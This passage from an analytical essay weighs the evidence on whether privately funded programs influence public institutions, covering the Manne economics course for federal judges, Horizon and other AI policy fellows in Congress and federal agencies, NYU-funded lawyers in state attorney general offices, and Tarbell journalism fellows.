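Ash and colleagues rely mainly on the waiting list to rule this out. Late applicants had to wait, so the year a judge attended depended partly on who had applied sooner. The appointing president's party didn't predict when a judge attended, although older judges tended to go earlier. The effects on language and agency votes were at least as large in the years before 1987, when places were scarce, as in the full sample.

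A waiting list is weaker evidence than a lottery, though, because it delays people without changing their reasons for applying. A judge whose views shifted in 1979 might still have attended in 1980. This is of some concern here because judges were already voting against agencies more often before they took the course. When the researchers give each judge a separate trend, or adjust for years in which a judge had no agency cases, this earlier rise disappears and the effect remains. They still say they can't fully rule out that the course reinforced a shift already under way.

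The waiting list is little help for studying prison sentences, because the sentencing data begin in 1992, several years after the course stopped turning applicants away. Sentences were flat before judges attended, which is reassuring, but the result did not hold up in a stricter test that allows for nonlinear trends.

Even if the course caused the changes, it isn't clear which part of it was responsible. Ash and colleagues argue that economics was especially persuasive because it is a rigorous social science whose practitioners have reputations to protect. Their data can't test this, since no similar group of judges spent two weeks at a beach hotel studying another subject, such as legal history. The estimates also include any effect of the material the center mailed to graduates, its invitations to later events, and the advanced courses some of them took.

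The judges' language moved toward economics but not toward law journals in general, which suggests the change wasn't just a more academic style. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who attended before she joined the Supreme Court, thanked Manne for "lifting the veil on such mysteries as regression analyses." Yet graduates did not use more statistical language afterward, and may have used less. They seem to have picked up economic concepts more than methods for testing claims.

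### What the earlier drafts claimed

*Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2017) circulated for almost nine years before publication, and people still cite the early versions. Ash, Chen and Naidu wrote that the training predicted judges' decisions better than political party did. They also found that economics language spread to colleagues who had sat with graduates of the course. They reported that graduates gave sentences 20%, or about ten months, longer after *United States v. Booker*, the 2005 Supreme Court decision that gave judges more freedom in sentencing.

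Ash, Chen and Naidu added tax cases in another version, written in March 2019 and circulated by the Toulouse School of Economics in 2022. Judges who had taken the course voted against the Internal Revenue Service 8 to 13 points more often. The paper also linked the course to greater disparities in sentencing.

Further testing did not support the claim about colleagues. In the 2024 manuscript, the researchers found little evidence that judges changed as more of the others on their court took the course, and no evidence of effects among judges on the same panel. These results undercut the conclusion in The Intercept that training some judges would eventually spread the course's ideas through the whole judiciary.

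The antitrust claim became weaker too. In their 2022 draft, Ash and colleagues reported some evidence that graduates favored laxer enforcement, and said their data could rule out a move toward stricter enforcement. In the later manuscript, some short-run estimates are positive and others negative, and most are too imprecise to interpret. The donors' interest in antitrust is well documented, but the evidence that they got the rulings they wanted is poor.

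The *Booker* result, the comparison with party and the tax result are missing from the manuscript. Authors cut results for many reasons, including length, so this doesn't mean the results were wrong. But the *Booker* analysis compared graduates with judges who had never attended, and the researchers later decided that those judges were not a suitable comparison group.

The biggest change was in how much of the courts' rightward shift the course might explain. The Intercept gave a range of 28% to 42%. By 2022 the figure was between a quarter and a third, and by 2024 it was 10%. The last calculation uses a separate set of appeals that scholars had coded by hand as liberal or conservative. In economic cases, the course raised the chance of a conservative vote by an estimated 0.05 over a judge's career. About 40% of circuit judges attended, and conservative voting rose by about 0.2 in total,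 so the share is:

0.05 × 0.4 / 0.2 = 10%

The estimate of 0.05 has a standard error of 0.07. With that uncertainty included, the calculation gives a range from below zero to almost 40%, so even the lower figure is very uncertain.

The manuscript also gives a much larger short-run figure from the same data, a rise of 30 percentage points in conservative votes on economic cases. The 2022 draft has the same coefficient, 0.304, but on a scale from −1 (a liberal vote) to 1 (a conservative vote). On that scale, the coefficient would mean a rise of about 15 percentage points.

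These calculations all leave out precedent. Ash and colleagues counted 28,720 circuit opinions by graduates of the course, and later circuit cases cited those opinions more than 300,000 times. These counts show how far a change in the judges' reasoning could have spread, but most of the opinions would probably have come out the same way without the course.

### Seminars on the environment

Other groups imitated Manne's center. In the 1990s the Foundation for Research on Economics and the Environment (FREE), a Montana group that favors market approaches to environmental problems, ran expenses-paid seminars for federal judges. Community Rights Counsel, a public-interest law firm that defended environmental rules, attacked such programs in its 2000 report *Nothing for Free*. The firm counted more than 230 federal judges who had attended privately funded seminars between 1992 and 1998, and pointed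 out that some of the funders also paid for lawsuits against environmental regulation. FREE's organizers replied that donors did not control what the seminars taught and that judges could make up their own minds.

The report was strongest on money and attendance. Its evidence on rulings came from individual cases, including one in which a judge changed his vote after attending a seminar. That case compares one judge before and after the seminar, but not with colleagues who didn't attend, so it can't show whether he would have changed his vote anyway. A case from the 2022 draft by Ash and colleagues shows how such examples can mislead. In 1983 Ginsburg, who had taken Manne's course the year before, wrote an appeals court opinion overturning an order of the National Labor Relations Board. Antonin Scalia, who never attended the course, was on the same panel and voted the same way, so her vote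 is not clear evidence of the course's influence.

The organizers' reply doesn't settle much either. Donors had no say over admission to Manne's course, and the judges who attended were experienced and independent, but their rulings probably changed anyway. Funders don't need to control the lessons if they like what an instructor already teaches.

The Judicial Conference, which sets policy for the federal courts, responded to the controversy by requiring disclosure. Since 2007, organizers of many privately funded seminars have had to disclose their funding, topics and speakers if they want to cover judges' expenses, and judges have had to report that they attended. A party to a lawsuit can therefore see who paid for a judge's trip, though not whether the trip affected the ruling. The policy also creates a dated attendance record of the kind Ash and colleagues had to assemble from a published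 list, the center's own files and freedom-of-information requests.

### Why congressional staff are harder to study

The Manne study was possible because of how federal courts work. Judges serve for life, so the same person decides similar questions for years before and after a course. Their votes are public, and circuit judges explain many of their decisions in writing. Courts assign them cases largely at random. It also helped that hundreds of judges took the course over more than two decades, and that in many of those years some had to wait to attend.

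Researchers have almost none of these advantages when they study congressional fellows. Most fellows have never held a similar job, so there is no earlier record to compare their work with. Their memos stay inside the office, and the member casts the vote. Fellows also choose their hosts and may influence which subjects they work on, whereas judges have to take the cases they are assigned. To study influence on a single bill, researchers usually have to rely on process tracing, which means reconstructing step by step how a decision was made.

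The office leaves a public record of bills, votes and questions at hearings. A researcher could treat the fellow's arrival like the judges' economics course, and compare offices that received an AI fellow this year with offices that asked for one and had to wait. But an office is most likely to ask for an AI fellow when it already plans to work on AI, so its record would probably have changed that year even without the fellow.

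## Privately funded AI fellows in Congress and federal agencies

Since 2023, journalists and a senior Republican senator have investigated whether donors shape AI policy by paying the salaries of fellows in Congress and federal agencies. They have established where many of the fellows worked and who paid them, but have learned much less about what the fellows did, partly because Congress barely enforces its disclosure rules for fellows. Some of the press coverage also relied on the wrong law.

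### How a fellow reaches an office

Horizon's applicants choose a track before they choose an office. The call for applications that Binghamton University reposted lists three tracks (the executive branch, Congress and think tanks) and limits junior fellows to think tanks.

It isn't entirely clear whether Horizon or the fellows propose matches. In the call for the 2026 class, posted on the job board PCDN, Horizon wrote that it "connects them with prospective host organizations." In the 2027 call, fellows decide which hosts to pursue and Horizon helps with introductions. The two calls could describe the same process, in which Horizon suggests some offices and fellows find others. A tally of who first named each office would help show how much Horizon steers placements, but only Horizon could produce one.

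The host can always refuse a fellow, and House members have a formal right to select or approve the fellows in their offices. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that a fellow can spend the first year at a think tank and the second in Congress, or the reverse.

In *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* (2026), Horizon announced an AI Rapid Response Fellowship that moves people who already have policy experience into federal offices as soon as possible. Horizon's introductions probably matter more here, since these fellows have less time to find offices on their own.

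Fellows can do much the same work as regular staff. Open Philanthropy wrote on its website that they would be "drafting legislation" and "educating members and colleagues on technology issues." House and Senate ethics guidance restricts which subjects a fellow may work on and requires that the fellowship mainly benefit the fellow, but it does not forbid fellows to draft bills.

### The law that journalists cited

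In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Politico wrote that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 (IPA) lets nonprofits pay fellows on Capitol Hill and in the federal government. The Washington Examiner repeated this two years later. The claim is right about federal agencies but probably wrong about Congress.

The act covers assignments between outside organizations and a "Federal agency." In Title 5 of the U.S. Code, that term includes executive agencies, the courts and several legislative bodies, among them the Library of Congress, the Congressional Budget Office and the Botanic Garden. The list does not include committees or the offices of senators and representatives. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, can add "similar agencies" of the legislative branch, but a senator's office is not much like the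 legislative bodies already listed. Unless OPM has made such an addition, fellows in Congress work under House and Senate ethics rules instead.

The three sets of rules differ in ways that matter for the dispute:

| | Federal agencies | Senate | House |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for accepting a fellow | Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Exception for educational programs | Exception for educational programs |
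| Forbidden work | Matters that affect the employer's finances | Issues related to the funder's interests | Duties that benefit the sponsor, directly or indirectly |
| Public record of outside pay | No complete central record | Regular reports by the supervisor | None required |

An IPA assignment can last two years, and the agency head can extend it by up to two more. One of the nonprofit's main functions must be providing advisory, research, educational or similar services to governments or universities. Federal conflict-of-interest law applies to people on these assignments, but it mostly covers financial interests. A foundation focused on pandemics has no financial stake in a rule on laboratory safety, so its focus wouldn't bar a fellow from working on the subject.

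### Whose interests count

The House and Senate ban private subsidies for official work but make an exception for fellowships because they are supposed to educate the fellow. The Senate Ethics Committee's *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts* lets the supervising senator decide whether a program qualifies.

In one passage, the committee says the ban on conflicts applies to fellows whose money comes primarily from "a single company, individual, or industry." In another, it says the ban applies whenever an outside entity funds the program.

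Under the narrower version, a lot depends on whether Moskovitz and Tuna supply most of Horizon's money, which public records don't show for recent classes. They were the main source of money for the first class, which Open Philanthropy funded directly. Under the broader version, the effect depends on whether the "entity" is Horizon or its donors. Horizon says it takes no policy positions, so a ban on working on Horizon's own interests would exclude very little. A ban on working on Open Philanthropy's interests could exclude AI safety altogether, if "interest" covers causes as well as money.

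Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight (POGO) relied on roughly this broad view when he criticized Horizon's fellowship. An example in the House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) suggests a narrower view. In it, a scientist whose drug company still pays her salary may join the Science Committee's staff, provided she doesn't work on legislation that will directly benefit the company. She could presumably still work on most science policy, but the manual's general rule also covers indirect benefits, which would rule out more of that work.

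Even a conflict-of-interest rule limited to financial interests is hard to apply to AI. Critics told Politico that a licensing system for advanced AI would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from smaller competitors. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, though he said any returns would go to philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, argued that the rules under discussion would burden the biggest companies most. An Anthropic co-founder had also publicly opposed licensing. An ethics officer would have to determine who would gain from a bill before deciding whether a fellow could work on it.

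The requirement that fellowships be educational may be a bigger problem for the programs. Under the Senate's guidance, a fellowship can't be used to perform "core functions of Senate employees." Yet the usual argument for AI fellows is that offices have nobody else to do the work. The more an office relies on a fellow for its AI policy, the harder it is to claim that the fellowship is mainly educational. A senator can fairly answer that people learn the job by doing real work, but that argument would justify nearly any unpaid labor.

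### Poor enforcement

Senate supervisors must publicly report the source and amount of a fellow's outside pay if the fellow serves for more than four weeks. They file these reports at the start of the fellowship, every quarter and at the end. Fellows must also disclose their own finances if they serve more than 60 days and their pay meets a threshold, which was $150,160 in 2025. That is above the $130,000 that most Horizon fellows now earn but below the $190,000 that TechCongress offers its AI safety fellows.

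*Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*, by the watchdog POGO, compared the Senate's paper files with the names that fellowship programs had published. AAAS listed 230 Senate placements between 2008 and 2018. Only 42% of these fellows had at least one of the two required forms on file, and 30% had both. Fellows of the American Political Science Association did slightly worse. About 14% of the 442 pay reports that the Senate received from April 2016 to July 2018 didn't name the source of the money.

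POGO runs its own congressional fellowship, so it has a stake in the subject, but it publishes its fellows' stipends and mostly limits its contact with them to employment matters. Its figures predate the AI fellowships, but they show that missing forms were common, which is a reason not to treat a missing form as a sign that anyone was hiding something.

A complete form may not identify the original donor either. POGO found that four fellows from an Asian American leadership institute had correctly named the institute as the source of their pay. They did not have to list the institute's fellowship sponsors, which included Coca-Cola and the American Petroleum Institute. A Horizon fellow could likewise name Horizon without listing Open Philanthropy. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, told Politico there should be full disclosure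 of where fellows come from.

POGO also found a case in which a fellow's work was unusually well documented. In 2016 the American Nuclear Society paid $60,000 to a fellow on the Senate energy committee, which was working on an energy bill. The society endorsed the bill and had lobbied for nuclear provisions that senators added to it. The fellow wrote on the society's blog about helping with the bill and its amendments, and Senator Lisa Murkowski later thanked the fellow by name for that work. POGO couldn't tell which sections the fellow had worked on, and the society said it kept its fellows at arm's length.

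### Politico's October 2023 investigation

Politico had less evidence about Horizon. It used grant records and Horizon's website to establish who paid the fellows and where they worked. Photographs it obtained from a closed Senate forum on AI showed at least two Horizon fellows in the room. It also asked the host offices about the fellows and interviewed critics of Open Philanthropy.

| Host office | What Politico established | How the office replied |
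|---|---|---|
| Sen. Martin Heinrich (D) | AI fellow, present at the forum | The senator decides policy, and the fellow always works under senior aides |
| Sen. Mike Rounds (R) | AI fellow, present at the forum | No reply |
| Sen. Todd Young (R) | Biosecurity fellow | The fellow has limited involvement in AI policy |
| Sen. Richard Blumenthal (D) | AI fellow who came directly from OpenAI | Would not say whether the fellow worked on licensing |
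| House Science Committee | AI fellow | The fellow works on the committee's priorities under its policy staff |
| Senate Commerce Committee | AI fellow, later hired full-time | The fellow worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act |

Politico inferred that fellows "appear to be taking direct roles in writing AI bills" from their presence in these offices and from Open Philanthropy's general description of the job. It did not publish a draft that a fellow had written, or quote a colleague who had watched a fellow write one. The inference is quite plausible, because writing bills is a normal part of a legislative fellow's job. But we can't tell from it which provisions a fellow wrote, or whether those provisions differed from what the senator wanted.

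The article's most revealing document was an April 2023 email from Jeff Alstott, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, to members of the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic group. It contained a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI, which Alstott wrote had already gone to about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. RAND confirmed the email, and Open Philanthropy gave RAND more than $15 million that spring for work on AI and biosecurity. But Alstott was not one of the fellows, and think tanks routinely send proposals to congressional offices. If anything, the email weakens the case that fellows were needed to bring the idea of licensing to Congress, since dozens of offices could have learned of it without them.

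Zwetsloot replied that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and that Horizon didn't direct fellows to particular offices. He didn't answer when Politico asked how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. Levine said that many of Open Philanthropy's AI grantees didn't share its concerns about catastrophe. When asked how much Open Philanthropy had spent on the fellows since its first grant, Levine said the number was "in flux."

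### Why the fellows were in those offices

Heinrich, Rounds and Young were Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's main partners on AI legislation, and all three had a Horizon fellow. Fortune (2023) repeated this finding a few days later. These placements are very unlikely to be chance. If four fellows were assigned at random to four of the 100 Senate offices, the odds of all three senators getting one would be about 1 in 40,000. With ten fellows in ten offices, the odds would be about 1 in 1,350.

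Chance was never a likely explanation for this pattern, though. Senators who are writing AI legislation have more reason to want an AI fellow, and they also appeal more to fellows who want to work on such legislation. Horizon could have produced the same pattern by directing fellows to the offices that mattered most or by letting fellows and offices choose each other.

A rough comparison is a different program, in which AAAS recruited six AI experts for the Senate in the summer of 2023. Applicants had two weeks to apply, and those selected had two more to leave their jobs and move to Washington. More than 130 people applied, according to Knowledgespeak, a news service for the publishing industry. *Senator Offices Appoint Technical AI Advisors* (2023), a note from the law and lobbying firm Akin Gump, lists where the six went: the Senate Banking Committee and the offices of Bill Cassidy, Mark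 Kelly, Ron Wyden, Heinrich and Rounds.

Two of Schumer's three partners also got an AI fellow from AAAS. This suggests that these offices were attracting AI fellows from any program that had them, and that Horizon needn't have steered anyone there. It also makes Horizon's influence harder to isolate. If Heinrich's office became more interested in some aspect of AI that autumn, it had at least two new fellows who might have been responsible.

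In December 2023 Politico reported that Google, Microsoft and other technology companies had helped pay for the AAAS fellows. AAAS had already acknowledged corporate sponsors, along with foundations and individuals. The conflict of interest is easier to see here than at Horizon, because technology companies can gain or lose money from AI legislation. If the companies supplied most of the money, even the narrower version of the Senate rule would seem to keep the fellows from working on issues related to the industry's interests, which would leave an AI fellow with little to do. But the sponsors pooled their money and AAAS chose the fellows, so no one company could easily have picked a person to serve its interests.

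### Senator Cruz's letters

In July 2024 Ted Cruz, then the top Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, the National Science Foundation (NSF), and the Departments of Commerce and Transportation. He suspected that agencies had relied on privately paid fellows to carry out President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The order gave federal agencies more than 100 tasks, and six months later the White House reported that they had met every deadline so far, after hiring only 150 people for AI jobs.

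In his full letter to NSF (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), Cruz wrote that agencies could have hired more staff, paused other projects, given existing employees extra duties, or brought in fellows under the IPA. His office's announcement, *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries*, replaced the first three options with an ellipsis, so the quotation reads as though agencies would have had to use fellows.

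Cruz relied on newspapers for most of his evidence about fellows. He cited Politico's October investigation for critics' concerns and a New York Post article for the claim that Moskovitz was paying fellows at the National Security Council and the Departments of Defense and Commerce. He also cited earlier reports that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had funded jobs in the White House science office.

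Cruz concluded that "large AI technology companies" were influencing policy from the inside. But Moskovitz and Schmidt were wealthy individuals giving through philanthropies, and Cruz's complaints about them differed. He associated Schmidt's money with an agenda on algorithmic discrimination. Critics cited by Politico had accused Moskovitz's network of drawing attention away from that kind of problem. Cruz also named two officials who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but having worked at an AI company is different from receiving an outside salary.

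His questions were better than his evidence. He asked NSF to list everyone working there under the IPA or similar programs, with their titles, duties and written agreements. He also asked how many existing employees had taken on AI work, which would have tested the most obvious alternative explanation. NSF had requested funding to help support 1,630 IPA positions, but it has long borrowed scientists from universities this way, so the total is weak evidence about AI.

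The agencies had two weeks to respond, but none of their answers appears to be public. Axios' report on the letters, *Scoop*, suggested that a Republican win in the Senate could lead to a lengthy investigation. Republicans won that November, but Cruz doesn't seem to have released any findings. The government may not have had a complete answer anyway. Axios cited a 2022 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, which found that OPM didn't know how often agencies used the program.

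### Senator Banks and the GAIN AI Act

The Washington Examiner's November 2025 report focused on export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China and which many effective altruists support. In August 2025 Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act, a bill to give American customers priority over foreign buyers for the most advanced chips. Senators added it to their version of the annual defense bill, but Congress left it out of the final act that December.

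The Examiner reported that, while hosting the fellow, Banks's office worked with Senator Elizabeth Warren's office on letters about Nvidia's dealings with China. It was less clear about whether the fellow was still there when the office drafted the bill, and it didn't establish that the fellow worked on it. Banks's office did not respond when the Examiner asked.

The timing suggests that the fellow influenced the bill, but a Republican senator who wants to be tough on China could easily support export controls without an effective altruist's advice. The Examiner acknowledged that national security hawks also support them. Warren's office joined in the letters too, and the Examiner didn't link that office to Horizon. The dates of the fellow's term, early drafts of the bill or an interview with someone who worked on it would all be more informative than the timing.

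The Examiner had better evidence about two other fellows, from Horizon's own published profiles. One, at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had done work "supporting export controls." The other had studied how such controls could reduce combined AI and biological risks, while working at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that administers them. The profiles establish that the fellows worked on a subject that effective altruists care about, but not that they changed anyone's position. "Supporting" could mean arguing for the controls or just helping colleagues who were already working on them.

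The Examiner counted nine Republican and six Democratic host offices, a split consistent with chance. If each office were equally likely to belong to either party, a split at least this uneven would occur about 61% of the time. But export controls have support in both parties, so partisan balance is no evidence that the fellowships aren't part of an effort to promote them.

### Whether staff change what members do

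Suspicion of fellows depends on the assumption that staff influence the members they serve. Political scientists have some evidence for this, mostly about staff more senior than fellows.

*Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2019) surveyed senior congressional staff and compared their estimates of constituents' opinions with estimates from public polling. The staff were often wrong, and those who relied more on business and conservative groups for information were less accurate. Staff also tended to assume that constituents agreed with them.

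Both findings could apply to AI fellows. A fellow who considers engineered pandemics urgent may overestimate how many voters do, and may pass the mistake on to the member. A fellow also gives the rest of the office a new source of information, which could make it less reliant on industry. But the finding about interest groups is a correlation, and staff who already thought their districts were conservative may have preferred to meet conservative groups.

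*The Effects of Congressional Staff Networks in the US House of Representatives* (Montgomery and Nyhan, 2017) looked at staff who moved between offices. Members who had shared important staff voted more alike, and were more similar in how effectively they passed legislation, than otherwise expected. This is closer to evidence of influence, because a staffer can carry ideas and methods from one office to another. But members also tend to hire from offices they already resemble, and statistical controls can't completely remove that problem.

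A fellow has less authority than a chief of staff and usually leaves sooner. Based on these studies, we can reasonably expect some fellows to influence some decisions, but we can't infer from them how large the effect is. A fellow's influence is likely to grow if they stay, as the Senate Commerce Committee fellow did.

Fellows may also follow an office's interest in AI rather than create it. Representative Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who is recruiting an AI fellow for the next Congress, introduced a bill on reporting AI incidents in June 2026, as Irwin reported. In July he co-sponsored another that would require leading AI companies to be able to shut down their models. Moran took up the subject with his existing staff, but if the fellow had arrived that spring, critics could easily have credited the fellow with both bills.

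### Dependence on fellows and on companies

Supporters of these programs argue that, without fellows, Congress would depend more on the technology industry. Shaw (2026) reported in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* that a technology industry nonprofit had flown a dozen congressional aides to Austin, where they met executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia and other companies that wanted Congress to override state AI laws. Max Moran (2026) wrote in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* that six of the largest technology companies employ about 350 lobbyists, or one for every 1.5 members of Congress. The imbalance is real, although Moran's article advocates hiring more government staff.

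Irwin found that no House member appeared to have a personal staffer working only on AI, which gives the argument some support. But committees also employ specialists, and the party in power hires most of them, so these specialists can change when the majority does. GAO also has a science and technology team of more than 100 people, up from 49 when it started in 2019, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* (2026).

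Horizon has placed fellows with ordinary members and also with committees, where the argument is weaker. Its list of past hosts includes the Senate Commerce Committee and the House select committee on China, which Irwin describes as having a team of technology specialists.

Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Transformer that privately funded technology fellowships were broadly positive. But he also asked why Congress relied on the private sector for expertise "when the legislative branch can just hire it itself." Congress used to hire more of its own experts. The Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972 and closed in 1995, produced about 750 reports, all approved by a board of legislators from both parties. The office cost $22 million a year when it closed, and Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation estimates that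 an equivalent today would cost nearer $100 million. Congress could pay for that, but the $30 million that donors gave Horizon over three years would not have covered it.

Free fellows might make Congress less likely to hire its own experts, since a member with a capable fellow has less reason to ask for a larger staff budget. They might also make it more likely, by showing offices how useful an expert is. One example in TechCongress's favor is the digital service fellowship it launched in 2020 to help Congress work online. The House later created and funded a permanent digital service of its own. TechCongress's *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) also reports that 30 of the 130 fellows the program had placed had become full-time congressional staff. Congress, rather than a donor, now pays their salaries. But both figures come from the program, and some of the 30 might have found jobs in Congress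 without it.

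## Privately funded lawyers in state attorney general offices and reporters in newsrooms

Two talent programs are easier to examine than congressional fellowships, where outsiders can rarely read the fellows' work or the agreements that placed them. One, at New York University (NYU), pays lawyers to work for state attorneys general, whose offices must release many of their contracts and emails on request. The other, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, pays reporters, whose work is published under their names. Both place people in institutions that the public expects to be independent, and both say the host directs the work.

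### The terms for a free lawyer

NYU's law school opened the State Energy & Environmental Impact Center in August 2017 with money from Bloomberg Philanthropies, the charity of former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg. The American Tort Reform Association (2019), which campaigns for limits on lawsuits, put the founding grant at $6 million. The center recruits lawyers and pays their salaries while they serve as special assistant attorneys general on energy and environmental cases. At the launch, NYU Law said the main goal was to expand what interested states could take on.

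The center did not claim to be neutral about the outcome of those cases. David Hayes, its first director, had been deputy interior secretary under Presidents Clinton and Obama. The Capital Research Center, a conservative group that investigates liberal nonprofits, quotes the email in which he offered the lawyers to state attorneys general who could show a need and a commitment to "advancing progressive clean energy, climate change, and environmental legal positions." In *State Attorneys General Playing Unmatched Role Advocating for Environmental Values*, the center attributed its founding to the Trump administration's environmental policies.

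Each office also had to promise that the work would not get done without the private money, and certify that it could legally accept the lawyer. These conditions appear in the opening of a critical report that Econlib's *A World of LBJs* reprints. The center's standard agreement asked offices for periodic summaries of the fellow's work, within the limits of confidentiality. Minnesota's 2019 agreement let fellows take part in "strategy discussions and court appearances."

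The promise about need is unusual because it is a written statement of what would have happened without the privately funded lawyer. It isn't strong evidence, since an office had to make it to get a free lawyer. But it is awkward for the states, because either a private donor caused legal work that no legislature had paid for, or the attorney general's office made an untrue statement to get the lawyer.

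### What the records established

*Law Enforcement for Rent* (2018), by Christopher Horner, made the terms public. Horner was then a senior fellow at the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market think tank that opposes much climate regulation. According to *CEI Report Details Campaign to Privately Fund State Attorney General Offices*, obtaining the records took two and a half years of requests and, in some cases, a court order. They showed privately funded lawyers in the attorney general offices of Maryland, Massachusetts, New York, Oregon, Washington and the District of Columbia.

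In 2016 a member of an earlier climate coalition of attorneys general subpoenaed CEI for a decade of documents and donor information, and CEI went to court and got the demand dropped. A Cato Institute commentary that CEI reposted in *Bloomberg/NYU Center Embeds Lawyers In AG Offices To Pursue Green Causes* called CEI "anything but a disinterested party." CEI's involvement is a good reason to be wary of Horner's descriptions, but it matters less for the contracts and emails, whose wording doesn't depend on who asked for them.

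Investigators could use these documents to settle questions that remain open for Horizon. The center chose offices partly for their positions and restricted the lawyers to certain subjects, and its main donor was well known. The House Oversight Committee (2025) wrote to the center that it knew of no fellow who had worked for a Republican attorney general. The partisan count here only confirms what the director's email had announced, while Horizon's critics and defenders argue over what a count of Republican and Democratic offices means.

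Lawyers also sign public documents, which makes their work easier to trace. The Washington Free Beacon's *Meet the Bloomberg-Funded Official* links one NYU-funded lawyer in the District of Columbia to dozens of climate-related legal actions. The House committee cites the same office's public comments on gas stoves in 2023 and drinking water in 2024, as well as a Connecticut lawsuit against a natural gas company. No comparable list exists for an AI fellow in Congress.

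A signature still doesn't show what the office would have done without a funded lawyer. Fourteen attorneys general signed the 2024 comments, which supported stricter federal rules on lead and copper in drinking water. Five of them (California, Michigan, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Rhode Island) are on neither CEI's 2018 list of offices with funded lawyers nor the later list in InfluenceWatch's *State Energy and Environmental Impact Center*, a profile by the Capital Research Center. Those five apparently signed without a funded lawyer of their own, so the District might have done the same. But a funded lawyer may have drafted the comments that the others signed, or started comments that no office would otherwise have had time for. To find out, researchers would need the drafts and the lawyers' time records.

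### Supervision, budgets and lawsuits

States usually defend the arrangement by saying that they supervise the lawyers. In 2019, an NYU-funded lawyer in New Mexico was responsible for writing the attorney general's official analysis of a bill to make the state's electricity carbon-free by 2045. A critic complained to The Washington Times (2019) that someone on Bloomberg's payroll was giving the state's official opinion. The attorney general's spokesman replied that neither NYU nor the center supervised, directed or controlled state employees.

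The reply is probably accurate, but it doesn't address selection. A donor has little need to supervise lawyers in an office already committed to positions the donor likes. The center itself was less separate from its funder, because a member of Bloomberg Philanthropies' environment staff sat on its advisory council.

A better defense is that voters elect the attorney general in most states. One who campaigned on climate change is entitled to pursue it, and the center only helped such officials do more of what they had already chosen. But legislatures also have a say, mainly through the budget. Horner objected that attorneys general were spending resources their legislatures had never approved. The petrophysicist and blogger Andy May quotes the passage in *Environmental Collusion* (2018). An attorney general who can get lawyers from a donor has less need to persuade legislators that the cases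 are worth paying for.

Horner was more cautious about the law than about the politics. He thought the arrangement was arguably illegal in New York and at best in a gray area, with "neither prohibition nor authority." May reports that CEI sued to keep a funded lawyer out of Virginia's office. In 2025 Wisconsin dairy farmers sued their attorney general, arguing that the state's agreement with NYU denied them due process and equal protection.

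That July, James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, asked the center for its records on placements and all its communications with Bloomberg Philanthropies. His letter is openly hostile, and it dates the center's founding to 2016, a year too early. But the correspondence he requested could show whether Bloomberg's staff helped choose the states or the cases, whereas the contracts show only what the states agreed to.

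The program kept growing despite this. By 2025, InfluenceWatch listed ten states and the District of Columbia as places where funded lawyers had served. The center had also added a second fellowship. *Bloomberg-Backed Green Group Places Officials in State Agencies Tasked With Regulating Utilities*, in the Washington Free Beacon, reported that it was placing people in agencies that oversee utilities and approve pipelines. Louisiana's attorney general told the Free Beacon that this might violate ethics laws. If the center chooses these agencies by the same test it used for attorneys general, the arrangement will be harder to defend, because a utility commission is supposed to hear both sides before it decides, while an attorney general is an advocate.

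Horner thought the practice was more likely to be copied than reformed. In an article that CEI excerpted as *How Bloomberg Embeds Green Warriors in Blue-State Governments*, he suggested that the center could set off an ideological arms race, with other donors paying for their own lawyers.

### Tarbell's money and its firewalls

The Tarbell Center, founded in 2022, runs a one-year fellowship for people who want to report on AI. According to the Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* page, fellows train for three months and then spend nine months in a newsroom, with a possible second year. Salaries range from $75,000 to $135,000. Hosts have included Time, CBS News and MIT Technology Review. Tarbell first narrows the pool of applicants with a work test and interviews, and editors then interview the remaining candidates and make their own choice.

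Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in its Trace database of AI safety grants, lists $25,993,457 in gifts to the center from 2022 through 2026. Coefficient Giving supplied $23.1 million of this, or 89%, and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn gave another 8%. Manifund is not a fully independent source, since it passed along some of the smaller gifts, but the entry is much more informative than anything public about Horizon's recent donors.

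Tarbell's executive director, Cillian Crosson, says one firewall separates the donors from the center and another separates the center from the newsrooms. Abu-Fadel (2026) reported in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* that Tarbell also names donors who give more than $10,000 and asks newsrooms to disclose its support. People at Bloomberg, NBC News and The Verge's parent company told Semafor that their own editors direct the fellows. Nobody has published evidence that Tarbell or a donor changed a story.

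The firewalls protect decisions about stories, but before any story exists, Tarbell chooses the subject, trains the reporters and decides who reaches the final interviews. It says it judges applicants on "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment." But in an older advertisement, the Tarbell Center said it expected graduates to bring "their impact-focused perspective" to major newsrooms. That phrase could describe almost any ambitious reporter, though it is also common among effective altruists. Tarbell also recruits on their forum, where *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open* described ideal applicants as people already thinking deeply about what transformative AI would mean. As with Horizon, this may tilt the applicant pool.

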